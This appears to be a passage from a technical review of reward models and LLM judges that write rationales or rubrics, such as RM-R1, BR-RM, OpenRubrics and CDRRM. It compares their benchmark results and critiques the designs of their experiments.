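| Gives away the answer, no background knowledge | 46.8 | 89.0 |
| Background knowledge, answer not given away | 40.7 | 59.9 |
| Neither | 46.0 | 54.7 |

Most of the benefit came from rationales that leaked the answer. Rationales that gave only background knowledge also helped, but there were just 59 of them, and even useless rationales raised accuracy by nine points, perhaps because the model had adapted to the format.

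Rationales can leak the label in subtle ways, such as through the order of their sentences. ECQA rationales always discuss the correct option first, and a model trained on 5% of them reached 93.9% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 76.7% when Sun and colleagues shuffled the sentences of the test rationales.

In all these tests, the model received a rationale from someone who knew the answer, but a judge has to write its own. Sun and colleagues had T5 write rationales from the question and options alone, then trained and tested the answering model on them. Its accuracy was 44 to 46%, compared with 57% for a model that saw only the question and options. T5 is far weaker than current models, so the loss may not be the same size with them.

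### Rationales before and after the label in disease prediction

*Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares training on rationales with training on labels alone, a comparison missing from RationalRewards, though it does so in medicine. The models had to predict from a person's health history whether a doctor would diagnose Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia within five years. A language model that was shown the outcome wrote a rationale for each training record, either as a short paragraph (free) or in numbered steps (stepwise). Su and colleagues then fine-tuned two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, to output either the label alone or one of the two kinds of rationale followed by the label.

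They measured accuracy by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen future patient gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person without the diagnosis. Guessing gives 0.5. Over 504 configurations, the mean was 0.734 for labels alone, 0.604 for free rationales and 0.592 for stepwise ones. The configurations vary the amount of data, learning rate, base model and sampling method. Each fine-tuned model was sampled in seven ways, so there were 72 training settings. Tuning didn't close the gap, since the best configuration reached 0.849 with labels alone and 0.698 with free rationales. More data widened the gap, as going from 1,500 to 15,300 examples added 0.065 for labels alone and 0.030 for free rationales.

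Poor rationales don't seem to be the cause. A clinical expert rated a sample of them highly for medical accuracy and for staying within the record. Su and colleagues also point out that adding five worked examples with rationales to an untrained model's prompt raised its ROC-AUC from 0.552 to 0.648. This is weaker evidence, because they didn't test the same examples without the rationales.

The most useful experiment changed only whether the rationale or the label came first in the training target. One group of models wrote the free rationale before the label, and another wrote the same rationale after it.

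| ROC-AUC | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label only | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Rationale, then label | 0.738 | 0.676 |
| Label, then rationale | 0.814 | 0.788 |

When the label came first, the models did at least as well as with labels alone, so training on the content of the rationales was harmless. The harm came from making the prediction depend on a rationale that the model had to write without knowing the outcome. The errors fit this account. The best model with free rationales raised 86 false alarms on the test set, compared with 26 for the best label-only model. The model with rationales often treated smoking, high body weight or weak cognitive scores as sufficient evidence. These factors are sensible to mention when explaining a known diagnosis, but they are also common among people who never develop dementia.

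When RationalRewards compares two images, it puts each justification before the scores, the order that did badly in the medical experiments. Its format for single images puts each score first, but Wang and colleagues don't report a test of one order against the other. The medical result may not fully transfer to images, because a health record gives little evidence of what will happen in five years, whereas a misspelled sign is visible in the image. Su and colleagues also describe no consistency filter. The loss varied even within medicine, and in a single run on cardiovascular disease, ROC-AUC fell only from 0.669 to 0.632. Putting the label first would also mean that the model writes the rationale after deciding, so the reasoning couldn't improve the verdict. The rationale could then help only as an additional training target, as it does for the policy in RDPO.

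### Free reasoning and rubrics in judging answers about images

RationalRewards combines fixed criteria with free explanation, so its results don't show how much each contributes. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compared the two by prompting two untrained judges. The judges gave a verdict directly, after free reasoning (chain of thought), or with a rubric for the specific question. They judged text answers about images rather than generated images.

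| Preference accuracy (%) | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench | MLLM-as-a-Judge | VisionArena | WildVision | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, direct | 75.8 | 65.5 | 70.7 | 74.1 | 72.5 | 71.7 |
| with free reasoning | 72.5 | 60.2 | 70.2 | 72.2 | 70.8 | 69.2 |
| with rubric | 82.1 | 73.5 | 69.1 | 75.5 | 73.9 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, direct | 79.4 | 70.7 | 72.2 | 75.4 | 71.8 | 73.9 |
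| with free reasoning | 81.2 | 72.2 | 71.8 | 74.6 | 72.5 | 74.5 |
| with rubric | 83.0 | 72.5 | 68.9 | 76.8 | 74.0 | 75.1 |

Rubrics raised the average for both judges, while free reasoning lowered it for the first and raised it slightly for the second. But the rubrics gave the judges information as well as a format. Stronger models wrote them, and in Yu and colleagues' design each criterion comes with a reference answer and a weight, so a judge that misread a chart could find the right value in the rubric. This would explain why the first judge gained six points on Multimodal RewardBench and eight on VL-RewardBench, where many pairs depend on factual errors. It gained only 1.4 points on each of VisionArena and WildVision, which come from people's choices between chatbots, and that is about the size of the sampling error on 1,200 pairs. Both judges did worse with rubrics on MLLM-as-a-Judge.

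Training can change how much a judge gains from reasoning. In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a scalar reward model and a judge that reasons before its verdict. They trained the judge using GRPO, with a reward based only on the final verdict. They tested both models on pairs that people had labelled by a stated criterion, with ties allowed. On the seven tasks both models can handle, the scalar model averaged 64.8% and the judge 60.2%. This gap can't be attributed to the reasoning, because the models started from different base models and the judge trained on only 10,000 pairs, about 3% of the scalar model's data. The judge scored higher on one task, 61.7% to 58.4%, which was choosing between images generated from text.

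## RM-R1: a judge that writes its own criteria before reasoning

RM-R1 is a family of judges for text responses that first appeared in May 2025. RationalRewards applies the same four headings to every pair of images, but RM-R1 writes new criteria for each question and then reasons with them in the same output. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) call this format a chain of rubrics. They trained the judges in two stages, first on judgments by stronger models and then by reinforcement learning on the judges' own verdicts.

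### Criteria for chat, a worked answer for reasoning

The judge reads the question and both responses, then classifies the question as chat or reasoning. Chat includes factual conversation, rewriting, safety questions and general requests for help. Reasoning includes math, code and anything that requires specialist knowledge or several steps of inference.

For a chat question, the judge writes a rubric, gives each criterion a percentage weight and justifies its choices. It then compares the responses on these criteria, quoting or paraphrasing the responses as evidence, and names the better one. For a reasoning question, it solves the problem itself and compares both responses with its solution. Chen and colleagues made this exception because the quality of an answer in mathematics or code depends on its correctness, which a judge can check better by working out the answer than by listing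 criteria.

The pasta question could fall into either class, since it is a factual question that depends on some physics. If RM-R1 treated it as chat, the output might run as follows, with plain labels in place of the tags that RM-R1 uses:

> Type: chat
>
> Rubric: accuracy of the advice (50%), usefulness to the cook (25%), concision (15%), tone (10%). Accuracy has the highest weight because wrong advice would spoil the meal.
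>
> Evaluation: A correctly advises "a few extra minutes" because water boils at about 92 °C at that height. B claims that "water boils at a higher temperature up there", which is false, and a cook who followed its advice would drain the pasta too early. A is also shorter. B has the warmer tone, but tone has little weight here.
>
> Verdict: A

If RM-R1 treated the question as a reasoning task, the judge would replace the rubric with its own answer, such as "Boil the pasta for longer, because water boils at a lower temperature at 2,500 metres."

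The prompt doesn't require a score on each criterion or a weighted total, so the weights only guide the comparison, and the verdict can contradict the rubric. The judge has also read both responses before it writes the rubric. If it already leaned towards B, it could give tone 40% and accuracy 20%, and the rubric would look neutral while justifying a choice already made.

### Distillation, then reinforcement learning

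The training set has about 72,000 preference pairs, about two thirds of which involve reasoning tasks. Most of the pairs come from Skywork, a public preference collection. Chen and colleagues removed about 30% of Skywork because every rejected response in that part contained a formatting marker that the preferred responses lacked. A judge could have predicted those labels perfectly by looking for the marker, whatever criteria it wrote.

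For the distillation stage, Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged about 8,700 of the pairs using RM-R1's prompt. About a quarter of its judgments were wrong, mostly on difficult chat questions. OpenAI's o3 then received each wrong judgment with the correct verdict and wrote a corrected version. The student model learned to reproduce the resulting judgments by supervised fine-tuning.

So about a quarter of the training judgments were label-conditioned, and the leakage objection to RationalRewards applies to them. If Claude had chosen the pasta response with the warmer tone, o3 would have had to write a rubric under which the other response wins. The label-conditioned judgments were mostly on hard chat comparisons, where the choice of criteria matters most. Discarding the comparisons Claude got wrong, as Self-Taught Evaluators does, would have avoided the problem but left fewer difficult examples.

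The judge is then trained on the remaining pairs, roughly 64,000, using reinforcement learning with GRPO. It writes seven judgments of each pair and gets a reward of 1 for each correct verdict and −1 for each wrong one. The reward affects every token of the judgment, so a correct verdict reinforces the rubric written before it even if the rubric didn't influence the verdict.

Chen and colleagues give a mathematical argument for following distillation with reinforcement learning. Suppose a shortcut, such as choosing the longer response, usually agrees with the real reason for a preference. A distillation set that keeps only successful judgments will contain few cases where the two disagree, so imitation may not teach the model to tell them apart. If a fraction ε of examples show a disagreement, the chance that N independent examples show none is (1 − ε)^N, which is 42% when ε is 0.01% and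 N is 8,700. Reinforcement learning uses more pairs and keeps the ones the judge gets wrong, so it is much more likely to include such cases.

The argument fits RM-R1 only loosely because it assumes that filtering removes failures. In RM-R1, o3 corrected Claude's failures, so the pairs Claude had misjudged stayed in the distillation set. Training runs with a 14-billion-parameter model provide more direct evidence. Without distillation, training became unstable near the end and the reward dropped sharply, whereas after distillation the reward rose steadily.

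### Gains over earlier reward models

The ICLR 2026 version of the paper reports that RM-R1 outperforms much larger models by up to 4.9% on average across RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB. The 4.9% appears to be a relative gain over GPT-4o, whose average is 3.8 points lower.

| Preference accuracy (%) | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, scalar | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 | 78.8 |
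| GPT-4o, prompted | 86.7 | 72.5 | 73.8 | 77.7 |
| RM-R1 32B, with criteria | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |
| RM-R1 32B, plain prompt | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 | 81.5 |

The RM-R1 version with the highest average score is prompted only for a comparison and a verdict, with no instruction to write criteria. It skips the distillation stage and starts from a reasoning model that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 examples. It averages 2.7 points higher than INF-ORM, the best scalar model in the comparison, but only because of its score on RM-Bench. It scored lower than INF-ORM on the other two tests.

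The version that writes criteria starts from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. It scored higher than the plain version on RMB and on RewardBench's hard chat category (83.1% against 80.3%), but much lower on RM-Bench's mathematics questions (80.2% against 91.8%). Criteria may help with open-ended questions, but this comparison is weak evidence because the two versions differ in many other ways.

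The table also doesn't show that written reasoning beats scoring, because Chen and colleagues didn't train a scalar model from the same base on the same pairs. The advantage disappears at smaller sizes, where the 7B version with criteria averaged 73.9% and an 8B scalar model from the Skywork team averaged 77.5%. The scalar model's RewardBench score may be inflated, though, because its training data may overlap with the benchmark.

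### What each step added

Chen and colleagues built up the recipe one step at a time from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and tested each version on RewardBench.

| RewardBench accuracy (%) | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| + criteria | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
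| + task classification | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| + distillation (RM-R1) | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

Reinforcement learning contributed 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained, about two thirds. Chen and colleagues describe reinforcement learning alone as insufficient, which is true of the final score but understates its contribution. Criteria added 0.6 points, task classification 0.7 and distillation 0.6. Each of these three gains is about the size of the sampling error on the average, so their ranking means little. Distillation restored the accuracy on ordinary chat lost during reinforcement learning but lowered accuracy on reasoning.

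Distillation looks unimportant here because it came last. In another experiment, distillation without reinforcement learning raised the same model to 89.0%, a gain of 3.2 points from about an eighth of the data. Either kind of training seems to produce most of the improvement when it comes first. DeepSeek-GRM, described in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), shows a similar pattern. It also writes its own principles before its critique. It learns first from filtered judgments and then from reinforcement learning, which raised its RewardBench score only from 84.5% to 86.0%.

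It is unknown whether criteria still help after distillation. Testing this would require distilling judgments that Claude and o3 wrote without rubrics, then applying the same reinforcement learning, which Chen and colleagues did not do.

They did train models to output only the verdict:

| Preference accuracy (%) | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verdicts only, all pairs | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 |
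| Distillation, then verdicts only, all pairs | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 |
| RM-R1, all pairs | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 |
| Verdicts only, distillation pairs | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 |
| Distilled reasoning, distillation pairs | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 |

On RewardBench, supervised training on verdicts alone came within half a point of RM-R1 and scored slightly higher than the version with reinforcement learning, criteria and task classification (90.9% against 90.8%). RewardBench is therefore a poor test of whether criteria help, and the step-by-step results cover no other benchmark.

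The last two rows are the cleanest comparison, because both models had supervised fine-tuning on the same pairs and differed only in their target text. Reasoning made almost no difference on RewardBench but added 1.5 points on RM-Bench and 5.1 on RMB. Con-J, which learned from its own judgments, showed no significant gain from rationales. RM-R1's targets came from Claude and o3, so they could pass on some of those models' knowledge as well as their preferences. Those preferences may matter on RMB because its labels come from GPT-4's scores.

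### Branch-and-Rethink: a few criteria and a second reading

*Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) argues that when a judge considers many criteria at once, it examines none of them closely. The paper calls this judgment diffusion. Its Branch-and-Rethink model, BR-RM, works in two turns.

In the first turn, the judge picks one to three criteria from a fixed list of eight, including information accuracy, safety awareness and communication clarity, and notes the critical problems it finds in each response. In the second turn, it rereads the responses with these notes and follows an order of priorities that depends on the type of task. For factual and technical questions, it considers correctness first, then process, then presentation. For creative tasks, it puts the user's intent first, and for tasks with precise constraints, it puts adherence to those constraints first.

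For the pasta pair, BR-RM might pick information accuracy and note that B's claim about the boiling point looks wrong. On rereading, it would confirm the error and choose A without weighing B's tone. BR-RM selects from criteria that people have written, while RM-R1 writes its own.

Jiao and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The reward depends on the final verdict and applies to both turns, with a heavy penalty for output in the wrong format. The 8B model scored 91.0% on RewardBench, 85.0% on RM-Bench and 71.8% on RMB. The table gives the 14B model's scores and the effect of removing parts of the method.

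| Accuracy (%) | RewardBench, 14B | RM-Bench, 14B | RMB, 14B | Average, 14B | Average, 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full BR-RM | 92.1 | 85.9 | 74.7 | 84.2 | 82.6 |
| Both steps in a single turn | 91.3 | 85.2 | 73.3 | 83.3 | 81.6 |
| Two turns, no choice of criteria | 91.3 | 84.4 | 71.9 | 82.5 | 81.3 |
| First turn only | 90.9 | 83.2 | 71.0 | 81.7 | 80.0 |

Splitting the work into two turns raised accuracy by about one point over doing the same steps in one. Choosing criteria before the second reading added 1.7 points for the 14B model and 1.3 for the 8B model. Accuracy peaked at two turns and fell with three and four. Jiao and colleagues suspect that the model starts to report errors that aren't there when it checks too often.

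The 14B model averages 2.7 points higher than the best RM-R1 model, but even the version that chooses no criteria is a point ahead. Much of the lead must therefore come from something other than choosing criteria, probably the newer base model or the different training data. The ablation also doesn't include a model trained to reason freely in a single turn, so it doesn't show how choosing criteria compares with ordinary free-form reasoning.

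*Reward Reasoning Models* describes a competing approach in which judges learn to reason by reinforcement learning, without explicit criteria or examples of written reasoning. The 32B version averages 81.7% on the same three tests, level with RM-R1.

Jiao and colleagues measured judgment diffusion by having GPT-4o assign every sentence of a judgment to a criterion. When judging code, about 25% of the 32B reward reasoning model's text was about whether the program works. For BR-RM, over 75% was about either that or computational precision. This mainly confirms that BR-RM follows its instructions, because its prompt restricts it to a few criteria from the same list.

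A focused judge can also miss the decisive fault. In an example from RM-Bench, BR-RM compares two C++ functions, finds no critical error in either and prefers the one with a runnable example. RM-Bench pairs a correct response with an incorrect one, so BR-RM may have missed a real bug both times it read the code.

Generating the extra text takes time. On two H100 processors, the 14B BR-RM took 15.9 seconds per comparison and the 32B RM-R1 took 10.3, while INF-ORM took 0.25.

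### Writing and applying criteria with the same model

Writing its own rubric can change which facts a model looks for, though it gives the model no new facts. In an example from Chen and colleagues, someone asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A judge trained without distillation chose relevance, comprehensiveness and clarity as its criteria and preferred a bare list of 11 symptoms. RM-R1 gave accuracy the highest weight and correctly preferred a list of seven symptoms with explanations.

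But it checked accuracy poorly. It criticized the longer list for including vision loss, a known complication of the disease, and did not object to the other response's claim about dark patches on the hands and feet. A model that has wrongly learned that water boils at a higher temperature in the mountains could also write a sensible rubric for the pasta question and still choose B. When Yu and colleagues had judges assess answers about images, the rubrics included reference answers from stronger models, which could correct this kind of mistake.

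*Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports an experiment comparing forms of self-written guidance. Its judge, EvalPlanner, writes an evaluation plan from the question alone before reading the responses, so it can't fit the plan to a response it already favors. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on 2,500 mathematics questions using different kinds of plans and tested it on RewardBench. Accuracy was 83.9% with lists of criteria, 84.8% with lists of verification questions, and 86.8% with free-form plans. Before this training, the model scored 84.0%, and a version trained on verdicts alone scored 86.2%.

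So lists of criteria did no better than the untrained model, and free-form plans beat verdicts alone by only 0.6 points. This is evidence against assuming that a rubric is a better format than free text. The test included mathematics, which is poorly suited to criteria and where RM-R1 doesn't use them, but it also covered chat and safety.

Further training with DPO raised EvalPlanner's accuracy from 86.8% to 90.5%. According to the paper's formula, the good and bad judgments in each DPO example share the same plan, so the plan's probability cancels out of the loss. The gain therefore probably came from applying plans better rather than from writing better ones.

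Some evidence suggests that self-written criteria are useful when they are specific to the task. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), a model writes criteria for each subtask and uses them to score its own attempts. Before any training, its success rate was within 0.84 points of the rate when an external model, Kimi, wrote and applied the criteria. Replacing the specific criteria with one general rubric lowered the success rate by 4.49 points, to 67.77%. These figures measure task completion, so they are only indirect evidence about predicting preferences. On preference pairs, *RubricBench* (2026) finds that self-written rubrics remain worse than human ones even when models get more computing time. A bad rubric can also mislead a judge that would have chosen correctly without it, which is one reason to train models to write criteria.

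## OpenRubrics and CDRRM: criteria drawn from the contrast between two responses

RM-R1 writes and applies its criteria in a single output, whereas OpenRubrics (October 2025) and CDRRM (March 2026) use two models, a generator that writes the rubric and a judge that applies it. In both methods, a stronger model creates the generator's training data by comparing the two responses in each preference pair and writing rubrics from the comparison. A consistency filter then discards any rubric that doesn't lead a judge to choose the response labeled as preferred. The main difference is that the trained generator reads only the prompt in OpenRubrics, while in CDRRM it also reads the two responses.

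### Hard rules and principles

*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls its method contrastive rubric generation. GPT-4.1-Mini receives the prompt and both responses, marked as chosen and rejected. It first turns the user's explicit requirements, such as a word limit, into hard rules. It then lists concrete reasons why the chosen response is better and restates each one as a principle that could apply to any response. The instructions forbid principles that mention facts, names or events from the two responses.

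For the pasta pair, the concrete reasons might be that B has the physics backwards and that it spends two sentences on praise. The resulting rubric could be:

> 1. The response says whether to change the cooking time. [Hard rule]
> 2. The response gives factually accurate explanations. [Principle]
> 3. The response is concise and avoids unnecessary praise. [Principle]

Both responses satisfy the hard rule, so the choice between them depends on the principles. The contrast between the responses mainly shapes the principles, because the hard rules come from the prompt.

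Restating a reason in general terms can remove the detail that distinguishes the two responses. Suppose A correctly explains why pasta cooks more slowly at altitude and B gives a wrong explanation. GPT-4.1-Mini might turn A's advantage into the criterion "The response explains the reason for its advice," which B also meets.

The preference pairs come from six kinds of public data, and many of the labels don't come from people. For UltraFeedback, Liu, Xu and colleagues pair the responses that GPT-4 rated highest and lowest. Programs label the pairs whose instructions can be checked precisely, and two scalar reward models rank the responses to science and medical questions. A rubric that explains one of these labels therefore explains a choice made by a program or another model.

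### The consistency filter

A second model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, then reads the prompt, both responses and the rubric, but not the label. It first picks a "gatekeeper", the most important criterion that it can check objectively, then assesses each response on every criterion and names a winner. If the winner matches the label, the rubric stays in the dataset.

With the rubric above, Gemini would find that both pasta responses pass the gatekeeper, that B fails on accuracy and concision, and that A wins. The filter would keep this rubric. Suppose GPT-4.1-Mini had instead written:

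> 1. The response says whether to change the cooking time. [Hard rule]
> 2. The response explains the reason for its advice. [Principle]
> 3. The response gives specific instructions. [Principle]

Both responses meet the first two criteria. On the third, B's "two or three minutes early" is more specific than A's "a few extra minutes". A judge that followed this rubric closely would choose B, and the filter would discard the rubric.

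Some prompts come with a ranked list of more than two responses. Four responses, for example, form six pairs. A rubric passes if the judge is right on at least half of the pairs, and only the pairs the judge got right enter the training data. This threshold is easy to meet. With six pairs, a rubric would pass about 66% of the time even if the judge flipped a coin for each one.

### Predicting a rubric from the prompt alone

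The filtered data trains two copies of Qwen3-8B by supervised fine-tuning. Together they form Rubric-RM. Let x be the prompt, R the rubric and j Gemini's written judgment, including its verdict. The two losses are:

Generator loss = −log P(R | x)

Judge loss = −log P(j | x, A, B, R)

The judge trains on the same inputs it will receive in use, but the generator gets less information than GPT-4.1-Mini had. GPT-4.1-Mini had B's mistake in its input when it wrote the pasta rubric, while the generator has to predict that rubric from the question alone. The generator can learn that accuracy usually matters for such questions, but it can't infer from the question that one response has the physics backwards, or that in another pair both responses are accurate and one is far too long.

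This mismatch means the generator's loss can't fall below a certain level. Suppose that 60% of response pairs for a question lead to a rubric about accuracy and 40% to a rubric about concision. The generator minimizes its average loss by assigning these rubrics probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, which gives −0.6 log 0.6 − 0.4 log 0.4, or about 0.67. A generator given the responses as well might bring the loss close to zero. In practice, a generator given only the prompt can list both criteria, but the judge must then work out which one matters for each pair.

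Writing the rubric without the responses also has advantages. The generator can't fit its criteria to a response it already favors, whereas RM-R1 can. Developers can also store each prompt's rubric and reuse it for any number of responses. Even without stored rubrics, Rubric-RM took 131 seconds to judge 100 samples from RewardBench 2, compared with 171 and 260 seconds for two 7B versions of RM-R1.

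### Where Rubric-RM gained accuracy

Liu, Xu and colleagues tested Rubric-RM on ten sets of comparisons. The table gives the average and three of the ten.

| Preference accuracy (%) | RewardBench, hard chat | RewardBench 2, precise instructions | HelpSteer3 | Average of ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini, no rubric | 71.2 | 13.2 | 70.3 | 64.9 |
| Gemini with GPT-4.1-Mini's rubrics | 79.2 | 42.5 | 71.4 | 71.3 |
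| RM-R1 7B, from Qwen2.5 | 70.0 | 20.6 | 65.2 | 61.7 |
| RM-R1 14B, from a DeepSeek model | 78.9 | 30.6 | 74.6 | 71.7 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B, writing and applying rubrics | 64.2 | 8.1 | 60.8 | 57.7 |
| Rubric-RM 8B | 74.1 | 34.4 | 67.0 | 70.1 |

Rubric-RM averages 8.4 points higher than the best judge of similar size. But five of the ten sets test whether a response follows explicit instructions, which suits hard rules. In one example, a user asks for a vivid description of a character in fewer than two paragraphs. Two rival judges chose the longer, more colorful response, which broke the limit. Rubric-RM's generator had listed the limit as a hard rule, and its judge chose the response that kept to it.

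The two Gemini rows show the same pattern. Rubrics raised the average by 6.4 points, and nearly half of that gain came from the precise-instructions category. On HelpSteer3, whose labels come from human annotators, the gain was 1.1 points. On RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 79.6%. Rubrics therefore helped much more with requirements that a user had spelled out than with people's choices in general.

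None of the other trained judges in the comparison was trained on the same data as Rubric-RM, and the RM-R1 models also start from different base models. Rubric-RM beats its own base model, the untrained Qwen3-8B, by 12.4 points, but that gap includes everything its two copies of Qwen3-8B learned from GPT-4.1-Mini and Gemini about both judging and writing rubrics. The untrained model is also an unstable baseline, since it scored 21.9% on precise instructions in the October 2025 version of the paper and 8.1% in the February 2026 version.

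Liu, Xu and colleagues credit the contrast between responses and the filter for the improvement, but they didn't train a version without the contrast, one without the filter, or one without rubrics on the same pairs. When other researchers later retested Rubric-RM's rubrics, the rubrics lowered a judge's accuracy.

### CDRRM: a profile of each response, then a short rubric

In *CDRRM* (Contrast-Driven Rubric Reward Model), Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) object that most OpenRubrics rubrics contain at least seven criteria, although preferences usually depend on only a few important factors. As evidence, they report that when they removed a few criteria at random from the training rubrics and retrained the reward model, its accuracy on held-out pairs stayed between 95.2% and 95.7%.

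The result fits their explanation that many criteria are redundant, but it would also fit a judge that hardly uses the rubric. They don't report a test with every criterion removed, which would have distinguished the two. OpenRubrics' rubrics are also fairly short. In *Rubricon* (2026), which compares several rubric generators, they average 7.2 criteria on RubricBench, while those from the other methods average between 17 and 21. On three of four professional test sets, experts wrote longer rubrics than OpenRubrics did.

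CDRRM produces its rubrics in two steps. A teacher model, Qwen3-235B, first profiles each response on whichever of eight dimensions are relevant, such as factual accuracy, safety and completeness. Each finding includes a pass or fail, a severity from 0 to 3, a quotation from the response and the part of the user's request that it relates to. For the pasta pair, the decisive findings might be:

| | Dimension | Finding | Evidence |
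| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Response A | Factual accuracy | Pass | "At that height water boils at about 92 °C" |
| Response B | Factual accuracy | Fail, severity 3 | "Water boils at a higher temperature up there" |

In the second step, the teacher compares the profiles and writes the fewest rules that separate the responses. Here one hard rule would be enough: "The response must describe correctly how altitude affects boiling and cooking time." The teacher adds subjective principles only if hard rules can't distinguish the responses. The rules probably wouldn't mention B's gushing tone, because the profiling instructions exclude requirements that the user didn't state.

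CDRRM then applies a consistency filter much like the one in OpenRubrics. If the teacher had written only "The response must say whether to change the cooking time", both pasta responses would pass, and the judge might choose B for its detail, in which case the filter would remove the rubric.

The surviving rubrics train CDRRM's generator, which reads the prompt and both responses but not the label. It therefore has the information that Rubric-RM's generator lacks. In the notation used for OpenRubrics, its loss is −log P(R | x, A, B). The trained generator then writes rubrics for a new set of pairs, the teacher writes justifications based on these rubrics, and a judge learns to reproduce the justifications and the verdicts.

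### Three thousand examples and an untrained judge

Liu, Yang and colleagues trained the generator on 3,000 pairs from the OpenRubrics collection and the judge on another 3,000. They also tested the generator with an untrained Qwen3-8B as the judge. The last three rows of the table give the results of their ablation, in which every variant uses Qwen3-8B.

| Preference accuracy (%) | Base model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
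| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INF-ORM, scalar | Llama 3.1 70B | 95.1 | 70.9 | 78.3 | 81.4 |
| RM-R1 | Qwen2.5-32B | 91.4 | 79.1 | 80.0 | 83.5 |
| BR-RM | Qwen3-8B | 91.0 | 85.0 | 79.6 | 85.2 |
| CDRRM, trained judge | Qwen3-8B | 92.0 | 85.8 | 83.2 | 87.0 |
| CDRRM, untrained judge | Qwen3-8B | 90.4 | 86.1 | 80.8 | 85.8 |
| One-step rubric, no profiles | Qwen3-8B | 86.0 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 79.0 |
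| No rubric | Qwen3-8B | 79.7 | 74.7 | 74.9 | 76.4 |

The RMB scores are higher than those in the RM-R1 and BR-RM papers, apparently because the scores here cover only RMB's pairs of responses, not its lists.

With rubrics from the trained generator, the untrained judge averaged 85.8%, beating two fully trained judges, BR-RM by 0.6 points and RM-R1 by 2.3. The lead over BR-RM, which has the same base model but different training data, could be noise. The lead over RM-R1 is larger, though RM-R1 starts from an older and larger model. Training the judge as well raised the average by 1.2 points but did not improve the RM-Bench score. A 14B version with a trained judge reached 88.3%.

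The judge is untrained, but calling it that is a little misleading because it applies rules written by a trained generator that has already read both responses. In one published example, two responses solve a geometry problem, and one of the generated rules requires the final answer to be 1 + √2. The judge then only has to check which response has that answer. If the generator had miscalculated the answer, the rule would have led the judge to the wrong response. In such cases, the generator does most of the judging when it writes the rubric.

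The generator also needed little training data. The average was 85.6% with 1,000 examples and 86.0% with 12,000. A model is unlikely to learn much about human preferences from 1,000 pairs. It probably learns a procedure of looking for the decisive flaw and writing it down as a rule, and relies on knowledge from earlier training to find the flaw.

The ablation suggests that the profiles matter more than having a rubric at all. Rubrics written in one step added 2.6 points over no rubric, and the profiles added another 6.8. Liu, Yang and colleagues don't specify whether the teacher saw the two responses when it wrote the one-step rubrics. If it didn't, the 6.8 points measure the value of the whole contrast rather than of profiling alone.

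Neither CDRRM nor OpenRubrics compares its model with one trained on the same pairs to give only the verdict. When Chen and colleagues ran that comparison for RM-R1, the verdict-only model trailed by far more on RMB than on RewardBench. *RubricRM* (2026), which describes a judge for generated images and is unrelated to Rubric-RM, includes a similar test. With the same pairs and 4B base, models trained on labels alone scored 3.3 to 5.1 points lower on text-to-image comparisons than models trained on rubric-based judgments. With a 9B base, the gap was 1.9 to 3.9 points. This is good evidence that the written judgments helped. However, a teacher model wrote them, so they may have passed on its knowledge of images as well as useful criteria.

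Rubric-RM is the only baseline that shares both CDRRM's base model and its source of data. CDRRM's results table lists Rubric-RM's overall RM-Bench score as 62.2%, but that matches the October version's score on the chat category alone. The chat categories of RewardBench allow a fairer comparison. CDRRM with an untrained judge scored 93.9% on ordinary chat and 86.5% on hard chat, while Rubric-RM scored 88.2% and 74.1%. The 12-point gap on hard chat would be expected if reading the responses helps the generator, but CDRRM also had a different teacher and shorter rubrics, so the gap can't be attributed to reading the responses alone.

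CDRRM does especially well on the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, where the incorrect response has the more elaborate style. Its untrained judge scored 81.1% on these, compared with 76.1% for BR-RM. A judge that penalized long, formatted answers would also do well there, but it would fail the easy comparisons, where the correct response is the more elaborate one. CDRRM scored 90.4% on the easy comparisons and BR-RM 91.7%, so CDRRM doesn't seem to have just replaced a bias toward elaborate answers with a bias against them.

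### What agreement with the label guarantees

A rubric passes the filter if one judge, given the rubric, reaches the recorded label. The rubric may not have influenced the verdict. Without a rubric, Qwen3-8B is right on 76.4% of test pairs, so a filter that used it as the judge would pass about three quarters of empty rubrics on similar pairs. A stricter filter would compare the judge's verdicts with and without the rubric. Rubric-ARM, a later method, trains its rubric generator on the accuracy of the resulting verdicts.

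Agreement also doesn't show that the criteria were the annotator's reasons. If the annotator of the pasta pair had chosen A because B's praise was irritating, CDRRM's rule about boiling points would still pass because it also favors A.

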